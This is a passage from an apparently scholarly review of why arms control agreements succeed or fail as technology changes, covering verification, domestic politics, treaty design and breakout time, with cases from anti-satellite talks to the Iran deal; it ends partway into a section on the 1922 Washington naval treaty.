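Early satellites did only a few things, and American analysts were confident that they could recognise a Soviet satellite carrying a nuclear weapon. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned nuclear weapons from orbit but had no provision for verification. During the 1970s satellites took on many more military and commercial tasks, and some spacecraft gained the ability to meet and dock with others, which can be used to repair a satellite or to wreck it.

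The first talks on banning anti-satellite weapons ran from 1978 to 1979. President Carter wanted a ban that the United States could verify, but his officials thought verification would be extremely difficult. Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to count the American Space Shuttle as a weapon. The Americans replied that they would never use it as one, but could not find a way to let the Soviet side check. They also feared that Soviet satellites might conceal weapons. The talks had stalled well before the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979. The same governments had signed a treaty on long-range missiles that June, so poor relations do not fully explain the stall.

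Vaynman and Volpe date the second attempt to 1981–82, but their best evidence on it comes from 1984, when the Reagan administration told Congress that the ability to attack satellites was "inherent in some systems developed for other missions". The administration said that this made a comprehensive ban impossible to verify, and that inspections could create an unacceptable risk by disclosing information. This is almost exactly the problem Vaynman and Volpe describe.

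Vaynman and Volpe argue that the third attempt, in 1987–89, also failed over verification. American officials called for inspectors but would not accept the risk of admitting them. The memo Vaynman and Volpe quote on this point dates from January 1985, two years before the talks, so the evidence is weaker here. Still, in 1987 the superpowers agreed on a complicated system of missile inspections, which suggests that satellites posed a special difficulty.

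A government that doesn't want a ban can use verification as an excuse for rejecting one. Coe and Vaynman note that the United States sometimes proposed inspections it would not have accepted itself, because it expected the Soviet Union to refuse and look bad. Officials' statements about verification, especially public ones, are therefore imperfect evidence of why talks failed.

### How good is the evidence?

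Vaynman and Volpe published the criteria for their ratings, but they had to use judgement when a technology's features supported different ratings, and they knew how the negotiations had turned out. Two of the changes in their ratings come at dates that suit their argument. In their ratings, rockets become easy to distinguish in 1970, between the failed freeze and the successful limits, and space technology becomes hard to distinguish in the same year, between the Outer Space Treaty and the failed talks. The intelligence reports give some independent support for both dates. A stronger test would be to have people who did not know the outcomes rate the technologies.

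The groups are also small. The best one contains only two episodes, both mainly involving the United States and the Soviet Union. More than half of all the episodes fall in a single group. Victors imposed some of that group's agreements on defeated countries, so those agreements provide little evidence of what rivals would accept freely.

The study leaves out technologies that cannot be weapons or platforms by themselves, such as microprocessors, communications and manufacturing methods. Vaynman and Volpe argue that this makes their test harder to pass. Most of these technologies would have gone into the worst group, and because no international agreement limits them, they would have seemed to confirm the theory, even though states may never have had much reason to limit them. Leaving them out makes the study less informative about technologies that mainly improve other ones, although Vaynman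 and Volpe apply its lessons to artificial intelligence, which they describe as such a technology.

The theory expects agreements on biotechnology to fail, yet states signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972. Vaynman and Volpe count the treaty as support for their theory because its verification problems made it a flawed agreement. Calling the treaty flawed is reasonable, but the theory becomes hard to test if both a missing agreement and a weak one confirm it.

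Later events do fit the trade-off. Even after it came to light that the Soviet Union had cheated by running an enormous secret biological weapons programme, the United States opposed stronger inspections in 1991, mainly to protect its own research on defences against such weapons, according to a history that Coe and Vaynman cite.

The Soviet programme also exposes a weakness in the model. Coe and Vaynman assume that a successful attempt to arm becomes known at once, because a state with a new weapon will want to bargain with it, but the Soviet Union kept its weapons secret. If success can stay hidden, B risks punishment only when an attempt fails and A detects it. In the example above, this would cut the left-hand side from 0.378 to 0.108, and the deal would fail even with the smaller temptation of 0.17.

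### The objection to the advantage view

Coe and Vaynman argue that a strong temptation to arm increases the monitoring a deal needs but can't by itself rule one out. Suppose state A could monitor perfectly whether state B was arming, without learning anything else of military value. If B broke the deal, A would know at once. B might still get a decisive weapon before A could respond, but that would have happened without a deal too. Signing therefore leaves A no worse off militarily, and while the deal lasts both sides save the cost of arming and of responding to the other's arming. Under these conditions, a deal is always possible in their model, however much B could gain from the weapon.

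Similarly, they argue that a government that wants to stay ahead of its rivals should still prefer to do so as cheaply as possible, so a wish for superiority does not explain why it rejects every deal. Vaynman and Volpe add that the advantage view cannot easily explain why states fail to limit weapons that both would be better off without. In their account, both superpowers recognised that a race in anti-satellite weapons could make war more likely.

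The argument depends on A being able to compensate B for its restraint, and the more B could gain from the weapon, the more A has to offer. In practice, A might have to give up territory or influence to a rival in return for the rival not building a weapon it does not yet have. Many governments would find that impossible to defend at home, even if the alternative would leave them worse off.

The balloon declaration is also hard to explain on the verification view, because France and Germany refused to renew it even though it needed almost no verification. They may have refused because it left states free to build airships and so saved them little money, but the leading air powers did not offer to accept a stricter ban with inspections either.

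The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles is a better case for the verification view, because the superpowers failed to agree on these missiles in one round of talks and succeeded in the next. In the first round, from 1980 to 1983, the United States asked for inspections anywhere and at any time. American officials later realised that this would let Soviet inspectors into the most sensitive American factories. Some officials nicknamed the idea the "Fruit Loops" proposal, because the Soviet Union could have demanded to inspect a breakfast cereal plant.

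For the second round, American engineers found a way to check a Soviet factory without learning too much. The factory made the SS-20 missile, which the treaty would ban, and the SS-25, which it would allow. Both had the same first stage, but their second stages differed in size. A scanner at the factory gate could measure the second stage through the missile's container, so inspectors could tell which missile was leaving. A less revealing form of inspection made an agreement possible, as the theory predicts.

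But Soviet leaders had also changed their minds about inspections in general. At a Politburo meeting in August 1986 on forces in Europe, the head of the General Staff warned that inspectors would see how weak and disorganised the Soviet divisions were. The political leaders outvoted him. Coe and Vaynman quote the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, who later wrote that the old resistance had been "basically an effort to hide our weaknesses and inadequacies". Coe and Vaynman treat the change as a new assessment of the military risk. It could equally mean that Mikhail Gorbachev's government had become less afraid of the United States, which no scanner could have caused.

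## The view that politics comes first

The 1987 missile treaty may have owed more to new leaders in Moscow than to a better scanner. If so, politics may decide which agreements governments make and keep. On this view, hostility between states, their ideologies and quarrels inside their governments matter most, and technology only gives governments an occasion or excuse to leave a regime. It also holds that a weapon alarms governments because of who owns it. For example, British nuclear missiles could destroy American cities, but no American government has tried to build a defence against them.

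Gray's arms control paradox already depended on this idea, because he blamed hostility for the failure of treaties. An occasional paper from the National Institute for Public Policy (2026) devotes a chapter to the "fallacy" that arms control by itself can improve political relations.

### Willingness before inspection

Both sides have to be open to making a deal before anyone can work out how to enforce it. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, argued that the great powers were not, because their leaders did not think that failing to agree would harm them much. It took the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 to make the danger of nuclear war feel real, and each further decade without one makes that fear harder to revive.

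Governments also hesitate to look eager to cooperate. If American officials seem too keen on nuclear limits, Russia may ask for concessions over Ukraine in return, and some Russian officials would rather save arms control as a bargaining chip. Similarly, the more Washington stresses the importance of a hotline, the more China can show resolve by not answering it.

These obstacles would block a limit even on weapons that are easy to count from space. But Weisiger's essay applies bargaining theory to current events and doesn't test it against a set of cases. It also leaves open whether leaders would care more about failure if they thought a new technology was about to put them at a rival's mercy.

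### Agreements as a way to compete

A government can sign a treaty and still seek an advantage. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer, 2018) starts from the political scientist Robert Jervis's remark that anyone hoping to prevent war by limiting weapons needs a theory of what causes war. Scholars have several such theories, and each gives arms control a different purpose.

| Supposed cause of war | Purpose of a limit | How long it should last |
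|---|---|---|
| Arms makers, armed forces and a militarist culture | Disarmament, to weaken all of these | Until larger cuts replace it |
| Weapons that reward attacking first | Stability, by restricting those weapons | Permanently |
| Aggressive states | Advantage, by keeping those states weaker | As long as it helps |

The pursuit of advantage is the oldest of these. After winning wars, Sparta pulled down Athens's walls and Rome disarmed Carthage. A state that has not lost a war has less obvious reasons to sign a treaty that helps its rival, but Maurer collects several. Its negotiators may fall for a trick. Its leader may be weak at home and want the credit for a deal, as some observers think Gorbachev did. Each side may gain something different, or the two may disagree about which of them the treaty will favour in ten years.

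Maurer finds that governments have usually pursued more than one purpose at once, because their officials disagree and a leader needs enough support at home to get a treaty approved. Some American officials wanted the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty to be a permanent limit, while others wanted it to hold back Soviet defences until Congress would pay for better American ones. This complicates Trachtenberg's claim that the United States accepted the treaty because it misread Soviet leaders, since some of the officials who accepted it were still trying to compete with the Soviet Union.

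A treaty with such mixed support can collapse without cheating or new inventions if the supporters who always regarded it as temporary gain power. Technology still matters in this account because officials who seek advantage judge a treaty partly by how well the restricted weapon is developing, so a successful test may change what they want. Other scholars doubt that negotiations alter the military balance and think they merely confirm it, which would make treaties poor tools for competition.

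### Unrest and new leaders

Vaynman (2026), in *Enemies in Agreement*, argues that domestic political volatility can help negotiations between enemies. She defines volatility as changes inside a country that might lead to a new foreign policy, such as new leaders or widespread unrest. These changes make other governments less sure of what they thought they knew about that country.

Suppose that a deal with a rival who complies is worth 2. A rival who cheats costs you 3 if you have no inspectors, but only 1 if you have them, because they give early warning. The inspections cost 0.3, and having no deal is worth 0. These invented numbers give the following results:

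- With a 90% chance of cheating, a deal is worth −2.5 without inspectors and −1.0 with them, so you refuse.
- With a 50% chance, it is worth −0.5 without inspectors and 0.2 with them, so you agree if they can come.
- With a 10% chance, it is worth 1.5 without inspectors and 1.4 with them, so you do without them.

A government that was almost sure its rival would cheat may therefore accept an agreement once it becomes less sure, provided that it gets intrusive inspections. The rival may still be more likely to cheat than to comply. Vaynman calls this "risking". In the opposite case, which she calls "hedging", a government that has relied on an informal understanding with a fairly cooperative state begins to have doubts, so it asks for a written agreement and some exchange of information.

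Vaynman counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713. The book grew out of her dissertation (Vaynman 2014), which used data on agreements between adversaries from 1816 to 2007. After controlling for other influences, she found that leadership changes and public unrest each made an agreement more likely. In the book she compares pairs of states using logistic regression, which estimates how various factors change the odds of an event. She measures volatility by changes of cabinet or chief executive and by demonstrations, riots and strikes.

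The 1987 missile treaty is Vaynman's main example of risking. In December 1986, a Soviet adviser wrote that Ronald Reagan was in a "serious position" at home after the Iran–Contra scandal and Republican losses in the midterm elections. In September 1987, Reagan's officials met with him and argued over whether the new Soviet leaders meant to cooperate and how much verification to demand. The two governments signed the treaty that December, and Vaynman thinks their doubts probably made it possible. Her evidence is better for Washington than for Moscow, where she has to infer some of what the leaders were thinking.

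Her other cases include the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran and the 1979 peace treaty between Egypt and Israel, which followed food riots in Egypt and a change of government in Israel. She treats the 1999 Lahore Declaration between India and Pakistan as a hedge. The two countries were fighting at Kargil, in Kashmir, within months of signing it.

The theory covers when rivals sign and how much monitoring they accept, but not whether the agreement lasts. A change of government can also end a deal, as it did when Donald Trump took the United States out of the Iran agreement in 2018. Most of the openings that volatility creates must also pass without an agreement, since governments fall and crowds riot every year, yet states have reached fewer than one arms control agreement a year on average since 1713.

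### Leaders and their weapons

The political scientist Keir Lieber argued in *War and the Engineers* (2005) that leaders fit new technology to aims they already hold. He studied railways, the guns and rifles of the decades before 1918, tanks and nuclear weapons. He found little sign that leaders had chosen war or peace based on whether technology favoured the attacker, though other theorists had argued that war becomes more likely when it does. Hitler wanted an empire in the east before the German army had shown what massed tanks could do, and the superpowers kept competing for nuclear superiority even when each could destroy the other.

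The argument is part of a dispute over whether the balance between attack and defence has driven great powers to war, and scholars remain deeply divided. Maurer reports that some critics say nobody can reliably sort weapons into stabilising and destabilising ones, while others say that states ignore the difference when they make foreign policy.

Lieber wrote about wars, so his findings apply to treaties only by analogy. A government that already wants to leave a treaty might cite a new weapon as its reason, much as an expansionist government uses one to pursue aims it already had. But a government can hold an aim for years before technology makes it practical. Tanks help explain how Hitler defeated France in six weeks, though not why he wanted to. A new technology could likewise determine when a government acts on its long-held dislike of a treaty.

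### Counting exits

Two large studies of treaty withdrawal help test arguments based on famous cases. In *Exiting Treaties*, the legal scholar Laurence Helfer (2005) counted 1,547 withdrawals from multilateral treaties registered with the United Nations between 1945 and 2004, compared with 32,021 ratifications. At least one state had left 191 (3.5%) of the 5,416 treaties concluded in that period. Withdrawals became more numerous, but so did treaties and states, and the rate of withdrawal held steady or fell slightly.

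Older treaties lost members more often. States had left 14% of the treaties dating from 1945 to 1949, and Helfer suggests that some of these treaties may have become outdated. New technology could have made them outdated, but his count can't show whether it did, because he did not model the causes of exit and his records rarely gave a state's motive. Some exits were also administrative, such as leaving an old treaty to join its revised version. He excluded treaties between two states, which left out most of the limits that the superpowers negotiated with each other.

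Arms control treaties often require a state to give a reason for leaving, but the departing government usually judges for itself whether the reason is good enough. It can cite a new weapon whatever its real motive, so official explanations are weak evidence of technology's influence.

Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2026), in *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?*, look at motives more directly. Their data cover 198 countries and 534 organisations and include 387 withdrawals between 1914 and 2022, identified mainly by searching news archives. They combined statistical tests with case studies based on interviews and archives. Countries were more likely to leave if they were dissatisfied with an organisation, if their policies had moved away from those of other members, or if their power was declining. Nationalism, populism and strict enforcement were not systematically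 linked to withdrawal.

Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas see withdrawal as a way to bargain. About 90% of threats to leave are not carried out, and about half of the countries that do leave later return. A declining country has reason to make the threat early, before it loses more influence, while a rising country can wait for better terms. This fits poorly with the simplest form of the view that advantage defeats restraint, in which the state that has just gained an edge leaves. It fits better with Fearon's model, in which the declining side acts first.

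Neither study measured technological change, so neither can show that politics matters more. A new technology might even have caused a country's relative decline. The organisations also needed at least three members, a secretariat and regular meetings, which again excludes a treaty between two rivals. A state's exit from a body such as the International Lead and Zinc Study Group may be a poor guide to exits from arms treaties.

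Political disagreement is also a poor predictor of which states leave international organizations. *Exit from intergovernmental organizations* notes that many states disagree with their fellow members but stay, and argues that domestic politics decides which of them leave. Bad feeling after an exit may also be a result of the exit rather than its cause. According to Schmidt, in *Damaged Relations*, the other members of a treaty resent a withdrawal and later ratify fewer agreements with the state that left.

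### The same rivals, different weapons

The failed talks on anti-satellite weapons count against the political view, because the United States and the Soviet Union still reached agreements on missiles in 1979 and 1987. Poor relations cannot explain why they limited one technology and not the other.

The state of relations between two countries also does not reliably predict when they will make arms control deals. Egel and Vaynman (2021), in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, point out that Washington and Moscow made deals in the calmer conditions of 1972 and 2002 and in the tense 1980s. The United States negotiated new treaties even though the Soviet Union had built a radar at Krasnoyarsk in violation of one treaty and encrypted missile test data that another required it to share. The two sides did not resolve these violations until 1989.

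The transparency–security trade-off can also make the drawbacks of inspections outweigh a deal's benefits. In the example above, a deal was worthwhile when the chance of cheating was 50% and inspections reduced its value by 0.3. If inspections reduce its value by 1, because the technology is used throughout the economy, the same deal is worth −0.5 and fails. An opening of the kind Vaynman describes therefore leads to an agreement only if the technology can be inspected without cancelling out the deal's benefits.

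A defender of the political view can answer that politics covers more than relations between governments. Each weapon has its own supporters among officials, firms and legislators. Missile defence has such strong support in both American parties that American negotiators have worked hard since 2002 to avoid limits on it, as Egel and Vaynman note. The risks of inspection are also partly political. Early in the Cold War, Soviet leaders feared that openness would make their own people doubt the system's authority, apart from any information it might give American bomber crews.

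This answer is reasonable, but it makes the view harder to test. Almost any weapon has supporters, so a historian who looks for them only after the talks have failed will almost always find some. The explanation is stronger if those supporters already had the power to block a limit before the talks began, and if their position did not simply reflect how useful the weapon was or how hard it would be to inspect.

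### What dates and documents could show

If politics comes first, regimes should weaken after elections, coups, wars and quarrels, even when the technology has not changed. A successful weapons test should do little harm between friendly states. Rivals on bad terms should fail to agree about most technologies at the same time, and when relations improve, they should manage to limit even weapons that are hard to inspect. Some states should rejoin a regime after a change of government, even though the technology that supposedly drove them out still exists.

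If politics comes first, private papers should show that officials wanted to leave a treaty before the new weapon looked promising, and later used the weapon to argue for leaving. The view would be hard to defend if a government that had supported a treaty in private changed its mind after a successful test, while its leaders, domestic coalition and relations with the rival stayed the same.

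## The view that well-designed agreements can survive

A government that dislikes a treaty can usually find a reason to leave it. But an agreement can also fail while most of its members still want it, because its text no longer fits the technology. The first balloon ban, which had no procedure for revision, is an early example. Some scholars of international law think better drafting can prevent many of these failures. They accept that inventions will upset agreements and want negotiators to plan for it.

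### Too early or too late

Negotiators first have to decide when to write the rules. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described in 1980 why this is hard. When a technology is new, governments can still control it, but they don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are obvious, controlling the technology has become slow and expensive.

*A theory of international technology regulation* (Rabitz, 2025) extends this argument to relations between states. At first, a few countries own most of a new technology, enjoy its benefits and want to avoid regulation. Other countries bear some of the risks and want either protection or a share of the technology. Because nobody is sure how the technology works, what harm it might do or whether it will be profitable, governments also disagree about what they would gain from a rule. They usually settle for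 nonbinding declarations or guidelines.

Both obstacles shrink as the technology spreads and people learn more about it. But by then industries, ministries, laws and habits have formed around it, and changing course is hard. Rabitz calls this sociotechnical lock-in. The early guidelines add to it, because negotiators who later write a binding treaty tend to start from the existing text and change little of its content.

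His example of the early stage is synthetic biology, the design or re-engineering of living things. A handful of industrial countries and China dominate the research. Poorer countries have asked for access to the technology or protection from its risks, while the United States has avoided rules that would burden its firms or weaken their intellectual property. So far governments have produced non-binding guidelines on genetically modified mosquitoes and non-binding decisions under the biodiversity convention. Discussions under the Biological Weapons Convention have led to no specific rules.

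Rabitz uses nuclear power as his example of the late stage. Thirty-two countries were running reactors by 2024, and the number of international safety rules had grown over the decades. Yet even the 1986 Chernobyl accident did little to change their content. Within a year governments had agreed on two conventions, one on reporting accidents and one on helping after them, but neither dealt with prevention. The 1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety turned existing technical standards into binding law, but its provisions for reporting and review were weak. Rabitz blames lock-in, since the industry had close ties to armed forces, funding agencies and universities, and governments had set up international bodies to promote it.

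These cases illustrate the theory more than they test it. The claim that states would have written better rules without lock-in rests on a comparison with something that never happened. Governments may have kept the nuclear safety rules weak simply because they didn't want foreigners supervising their power stations.

The balloon ban fits poorly with the first half of the theory, because governments made it binding when they knew least about aircraft. Captain Crozier argued for a short ban partly because they knew so little. Uncertainty may therefore help negotiators, as long as they offer each state a way out if the technology proves useful. Rabitz himself accepts that good design can partly make up for bad timing.

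### Patching the law or losing it

In *International Law Does Not Compute* (2019), Matthijs Maas, a legal scholar who studies AI, argues that a new technology can lead to the development, displacement or destruction of international law. In development, states adapt the rules to the new situation. In displacement, the technology takes over some of the law's functions. *AI, Governance Displacement, and the (De)Fragmentation of International Law* (Maas, 2021) lists three ways this could happen: machines could draft rules and settle disputes, monitor and enforce the rules, or control behaviour directly and so replace the law. In destruction, the law becomes ineffective because states can't fill the gaps or because powerful states no longer see a reason to comply.

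Maas thought that states could in principle patch most of the gaps AI opens in law, but he expected AI to destroy important areas of law in practice, partly because it offers powerful states strategic capabilities that reduce their reasons to comply. Liu, Maas and colleagues, in *Artificial Intelligence and Legal Disruption*, think the same model can describe other new technologies with minor changes. The case for good design therefore assumes that states can patch an agreement faster than technology weakens it.

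### Definitions and lists

A treaty that names a device goes out of date when someone builds a different device for the same job. *A Review of Matthijs M. Maas' Book, Architectures of Global AI Governance* (Rayón Viña, 2026) reports Maas's argument that regulation fails when it focuses on an artefact instead of the social changes the artefact makes possible. The negotiators of 1899 partly avoided this mistake because their wording also covered aeroplanes, which nobody had yet flown.

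The Chemical Weapons Convention defines weapons much more broadly, treating any toxic chemical as a weapon unless the owner intends it for a permitted purpose and holds it in types and quantities that fit that purpose. Lawyers call this the general-purpose criterion, and it applies to newly invented poisons too. Because inspectors can't observe intentions, the convention also has lists, called schedules, of chemicals that its members must declare and open to inspection.

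Members changed these lists for the first time in 2019, 22 years after the convention came into force. Kelle, who had worked for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the convention, explains how in *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals* (2022). In March 2018 someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter in Salisbury, England. Britain identified the poison as a novichok, one of a group of nerve agents that the Soviet Union had reportedly developed, and blamed Russia, which denied involvement. Using the poison as a weapon was already illegal, but the poison was not on the main list.

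Members can change the lists without ratification by national parliaments. The organisation's Executive Council recommends a change, and it goes through unless a member objects within 90 days. If one does, the change goes to a conference of all the members.

- October 2018: the United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two families of chemicals.
- January 2019: the council backed them. Russia dissociated itself from the decision but didn't block it.
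- February 2019: the council voted down a rival package of five additions from Russia.
- April 2019: Russia objected to the first decision and Burundi to the second, so both went to the conference.
- November 2019: after Russia had dropped one of its five additions, the members adopted everything else by consensus.

Kimball notes in *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals* that Russia dropped its opposition once the other states had accepted the additions it had proposed. The changes took effect on 7 June 2020 (OPCW 2019), about twenty months after the first proposal and more than two years after the attack.

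Part of the delay came from secrecy, because states can list only the chemicals they are willing to disclose. The organisation's scientific advisers looked into rumours about novichoks in 2011 but could confirm nothing. In 2018 they urged governments to share what they knew in a way that would not help anyone make the chemicals.

They also disagreed about how much each entry should cover. The Western proposal described a molecule with four positions, each of which can hold a chain of up to ten carbon atoms. That covers about 300 billion possible molecules, not counting those with rings in their chains. Russia's version of the same two families covered seven molecules. Russia complained that the broader version would include chemicals that were not very toxic.

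In August 2020, less than eleven weeks after the new lists took effect, someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a novichok that even the broad version didn't cover, though it combined features of two of the new entries. It still counted as a chemical weapon under the general definition, without any amendment. In October 2021 Britain and 44 other members put formal questions to Russia, which sent back documents that didn't answer them. The members could have demanded an inspection, but Kelle doubted that it would settle who was responsible and expected it to deepen the political split.

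### Tightening rules without ratification

Governments have gone further in protecting the ozone layer. Under the *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*, members can tighten the limits on chemicals the treaty already covers, and the new limits normally bind every member six months after formal notice. Members must first try to reach consensus. If they fail, two-thirds of those voting can decide, as long as they include a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the others.

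The original Montreal Protocol required industrial countries to halve their use of chlorofluorocarbons, the main ozone-destroying chemicals, by the end of the 1990s. Members used the adjustment procedure to lower the limit to zero from 1996, with exceptions for essential uses. They have adjusted the protocol at seven meetings in all.

Adding a new chemical to the treaty is slower, because it requires an amendment that each country ratifies. The Kigali Amendment of 2016 added hydrofluorocarbons, which replaced the earlier chemicals but warm the climate. It took seven years to negotiate and came into force in January 2019, according to *Amendment to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*, an entry in ECOLEX, a database of environmental law. The Ozone Secretariat's *Status of ratification, acceptance or approval of the Kigali Amendment* (2025) lists 169 parties that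 had joined by 31 October 2025, nine years after the amendment was adopted. Some 30 had not. The difference between six months and nine years is good evidence that procedure affects speed, because the treaty and most of its members are the same in both cases.

The drawback of the fast route is that a majority can bind a state against its will. Governments accepted this for refrigerants and spray cans, which gave no one a military advantage and which industry could replace. They would be much less likely to accept it for weapons. Under the chemical weapons procedure, a single objection is enough to stop a quick change.

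### Expiry dates and exits

The political scientist Barbara Koremenos has the best evidence on how often states build in this kind of flexibility. She drew a random sample of 234 agreements on economics, the environment, human rights and security from those registered with the United Nations. The opening chapter of her book, *(Re)discovering the continent*, reports that 96% have some form of flexibility and that the typical agreement ends on a set date. Withdrawal clauses appear in 70%, and 19% have escape clauses, which excuse a state from some of its obligations in unusual circumstances. Koremenos (2016), in *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses*, found only 13 agreements with no withdrawal clause, no escape clause and no end date.

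Koremenos (2016), in *Flexibility provisions in the design of international law*, argues that an end date can make a promise more credible. A government that comes to regret a short treaty can wait for it to run out, while one that regrets a permanent treaty has to break it or leave. An end date also makes some agreements possible, because a state that can't tell who a new technology will favour may accept a five-year treaty but not a permanent one.

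The negotiators of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty argued at length about how long it should last. The United States and the Soviet Union disagreed with the countries without nuclear weapons, which feared committing themselves forever. They were still negotiating the duration six years into the talks, as Koremenos points out in *Conclusion* (2016). They settled on 25 years, after which the members would decide how long to extend the treaty. In 1995 the members made it permanent.

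The danger is that a treaty expires before its members agree on a replacement. When a treaty on American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons expired in December 2009, inspections stopped for more than a year.

Exit clauses usually require notice, which gives other states time to react or to persuade the departing state to stay. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months' notice and a statement of the "extraordinary events" behind the decision. North Korea gave notice in 1993 and suspended it one day before the withdrawal would have taken effect. In January 2003 it announced that it was leaving and that it needed to wait only one more day. It tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

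### Sharing the benefits

Countries also have more reason to stay in a treaty if they would lose something by leaving. Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises every member's right to peaceful nuclear energy and calls on members to exchange equipment, materials and knowledge. A country that gives up the bomb can expect help with reactors in return, and it may lose that help if it leaves.

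This bargain brought in many members, but it also helped some of them towards a bomb, because uranium enrichment can produce both reactor fuel and material for weapons. Iran cited Article IV to defend its enrichment plants. The Montreal Protocol also offers developing countries money and access to new technology, but a factory that makes a substitute for chlorofluorocarbons does not help its owner break the treaty.

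When the technology is too dangerous to share, states can offer something else. Rabitz suggests trading concessions on unrelated subjects, so that each side gives up what it values less. But he warns that such deals complicate the bargaining, and the right trade may not be available.

### The breakout clock

Good clauses are of little use if other states can't act before a cheat has the weapon. Three things have to happen in the time that breakout takes. Someone must detect the activity, establish who is responsible and convince others that it is a breach (attribution), and then respond strongly enough to stop it. In symbols, an agreement needs

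detection + attribution + response < breakout

Suppose that detection takes two months, attribution one month and an effective response six months.

| Breakout time | Time the others need | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 2 + 1 + 6 = 9 | Three months to spare |
| 6 months | 2 + 1 + 6 = 9 | Three months too late |
| 6 months, with instant detection and attribution | 0 + 0 + 6 = 6 | Nothing to spare |
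| 6 months, with a two-month response | 2 + 1 + 2 = 5 | One month to spare |

If technical progress cuts breakout time from twelve months to six, the agreement fails even though its terms are unchanged and nobody has violated them. Perfect inspection would not fix this, because the response alone takes six months. The members would have to respond faster, for example by agreeing on penalties in advance, or lengthen breakout time again with tighter limits on equipment.

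The agreement fails as soon as breakout time drops to nine months. If progress halves breakout time every two years, the agreement fails after about ten months. If progress halves it every ten years, the agreement lasts a little over four years. Changing the chemical weapons lists took about twenty months, which would be fast enough in the second case but not in the first. A review conference every five years would be too slow in both.

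When a state leaves an agreement openly, the others don't need time to detect and attribute a violation, and the notice period gives them extra time to respond. If notice lasts three months, breakout takes six, and the departing state doesn't begin work until the notice ends, the others would have nine months for a response that takes six. The same agreement could therefore withstand an open departure but not secret cheating.

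Other states need enough time to detect a violation and respond, but that is not sufficient, because a state will still cheat if it expects to gain more than it would lose by being caught. For AI, nobody can estimate how long detection would take without knowing what inspectors could verify.

The 2015 nuclear agreement between Iran and six powers followed this logic. American officials thought that Iran could then enrich enough uranium for one bomb in two or three months, and they wanted to lengthen that time to at least a year. Under the deal Iran cut its installed centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, from about 19,000 to about 6,000, and its stock of low-enriched uranium to 300 kilograms. The year covered only enriching the uranium, and making a working bomb from it would have taken additional time.

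The deal also set a timetable for responding to a breach. If Iran refused to let inspectors into a suspicious site, the dispute could last up to 24 days. A complaint about a breach could then take 35 days, and United Nations sanctions would return 30 days later unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. No permanent member could use its veto to stop the sanctions from returning. These steps add up to 89 days, which leaves about nine months for sanctions or force to work, minus the time it took to notice the site.

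The negotiators knew that this margin would not last. The main limits on centrifuges were to run for ten years and the limit on the uranium stock for fifteen. President Obama said in 2015 that after about thirteen years better centrifuges would have cut the breakout time almost to zero. He wanted to delay that point, which is reasonable if relations or inspections may improve in the meantime, but critics thought the expiry dates allowed Iran to wait out the limits.

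The United States left the deal in 2018, before the limits on Iran expired and while inspectors were still reporting that Iran was keeping them. Iran began to exceed the limits in 2019, and by July 2024 the American secretary of state estimated that it could produce enough fissile material for a bomb in one or two weeks. The deal set out a detailed timetable for responding to a breach by Iran, but it had no means of keeping the United States in.

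### Exits and strong states

The Iranian case supports the common objection that flexible agreements encourage states to leave by making exit easy. Koremenos replies that drafters can attach conditions, such as requiring proof of hardship or the other members' approval for an escape, setting a long notice period, or forbidding withdrawal in the first years. She argues that agreements designed for uncertainty are less likely to be broken, because unpleasant surprises are a major reason states break their word.

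This is plausible, but Koremenos's figures mostly show which clauses states choose, not how long agreements last. A simple comparison of how long agreements last with and without exit clauses wouldn't settle the question, because states probably insist on an exit where they already expect trouble. Koremenos also points out that clauses vary systematically with the problem being addressed, and asks why governments would take such care over details that didn't matter. Their care shows that they believed the details mattered, but they could have been wrong.

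Helfer's finding that states seldom leave multilateral treaties gives this view some independent support, since it suggests that leaving isn't very tempting in general. But few of the treaties he counted kept a government from acquiring a decisive weapon, and the temptation to leave is greatest when a treaty does that.

Strong states often write their own privileges into an agreement. They then have no need to ignore its clauses, which another objection says they can do. Koremenos found that one-sided monitoring and punishment are common in agreements between unequal states. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, for example, requires inspections only in countries without nuclear weapons. Such terms keep powerful states in the agreement, but they cause resentment among the others and put weaker limits on the states that could do the most damage.

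Good drafting can make a strong state's violation harder to excuse, though this is a modest gain. After the Navalny poisoning, Russia could not claim that the chemical's absence from the lists made it lawful as a weapon. Design helps most when governments want a limit to last but fear being cheated or trapped by it, and it can do little when they want the weapon, as France and Germany did in 1907. A fair test therefore needs a regime that its members still valued when the technology changed. If they used the procedures for revision and stayed, design deserves some of the credit. If they left without trying those procedures, something other than design probably caused them to leave.

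## Limits on warships, submarines and gas, 1899–1945

Between 1899 and 1945 the great powers tried to limit battleships, submarines and poison gas. They kept their limits on battleships for about fourteen years but broke the rules on submarines in both world wars. Armies used gas on a large scale in the First World War and hardly at all on European battlefields in the Second, although the major powers all had stocks of it. Many of the same governments made and broke these agreements, so comparing the agreements can show how much their success depended on the weapon being limited.

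### The Washington treaty

In the early 1920s most naval officers still saw the battleship as the core of sea power, and Britain, the United States and Japan were starting another race to build them, like the one that followed HMS *Dreadnought*. At a conference in Washington that ended in February 1922, they agreed with France and Italy to stop it. The treaty, printed in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922) in the American diplomatic papers series Foreign Relations of the United States, deals mainly with capital ships, meaning warships other than aircraft carriers that displaced more than 10,000 tons or had guns larger than 8 inches.

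| | Capital ships kept at first | Limit on capital ships (tons) | Limit on carriers (tons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 18 | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| British Empire | 22 | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| Japan | 10 | 315,000 | 81,000 |
| France | 10 | 175,000 | 60,000 |
| Italy | 10 | 175,000 | 60,000 |

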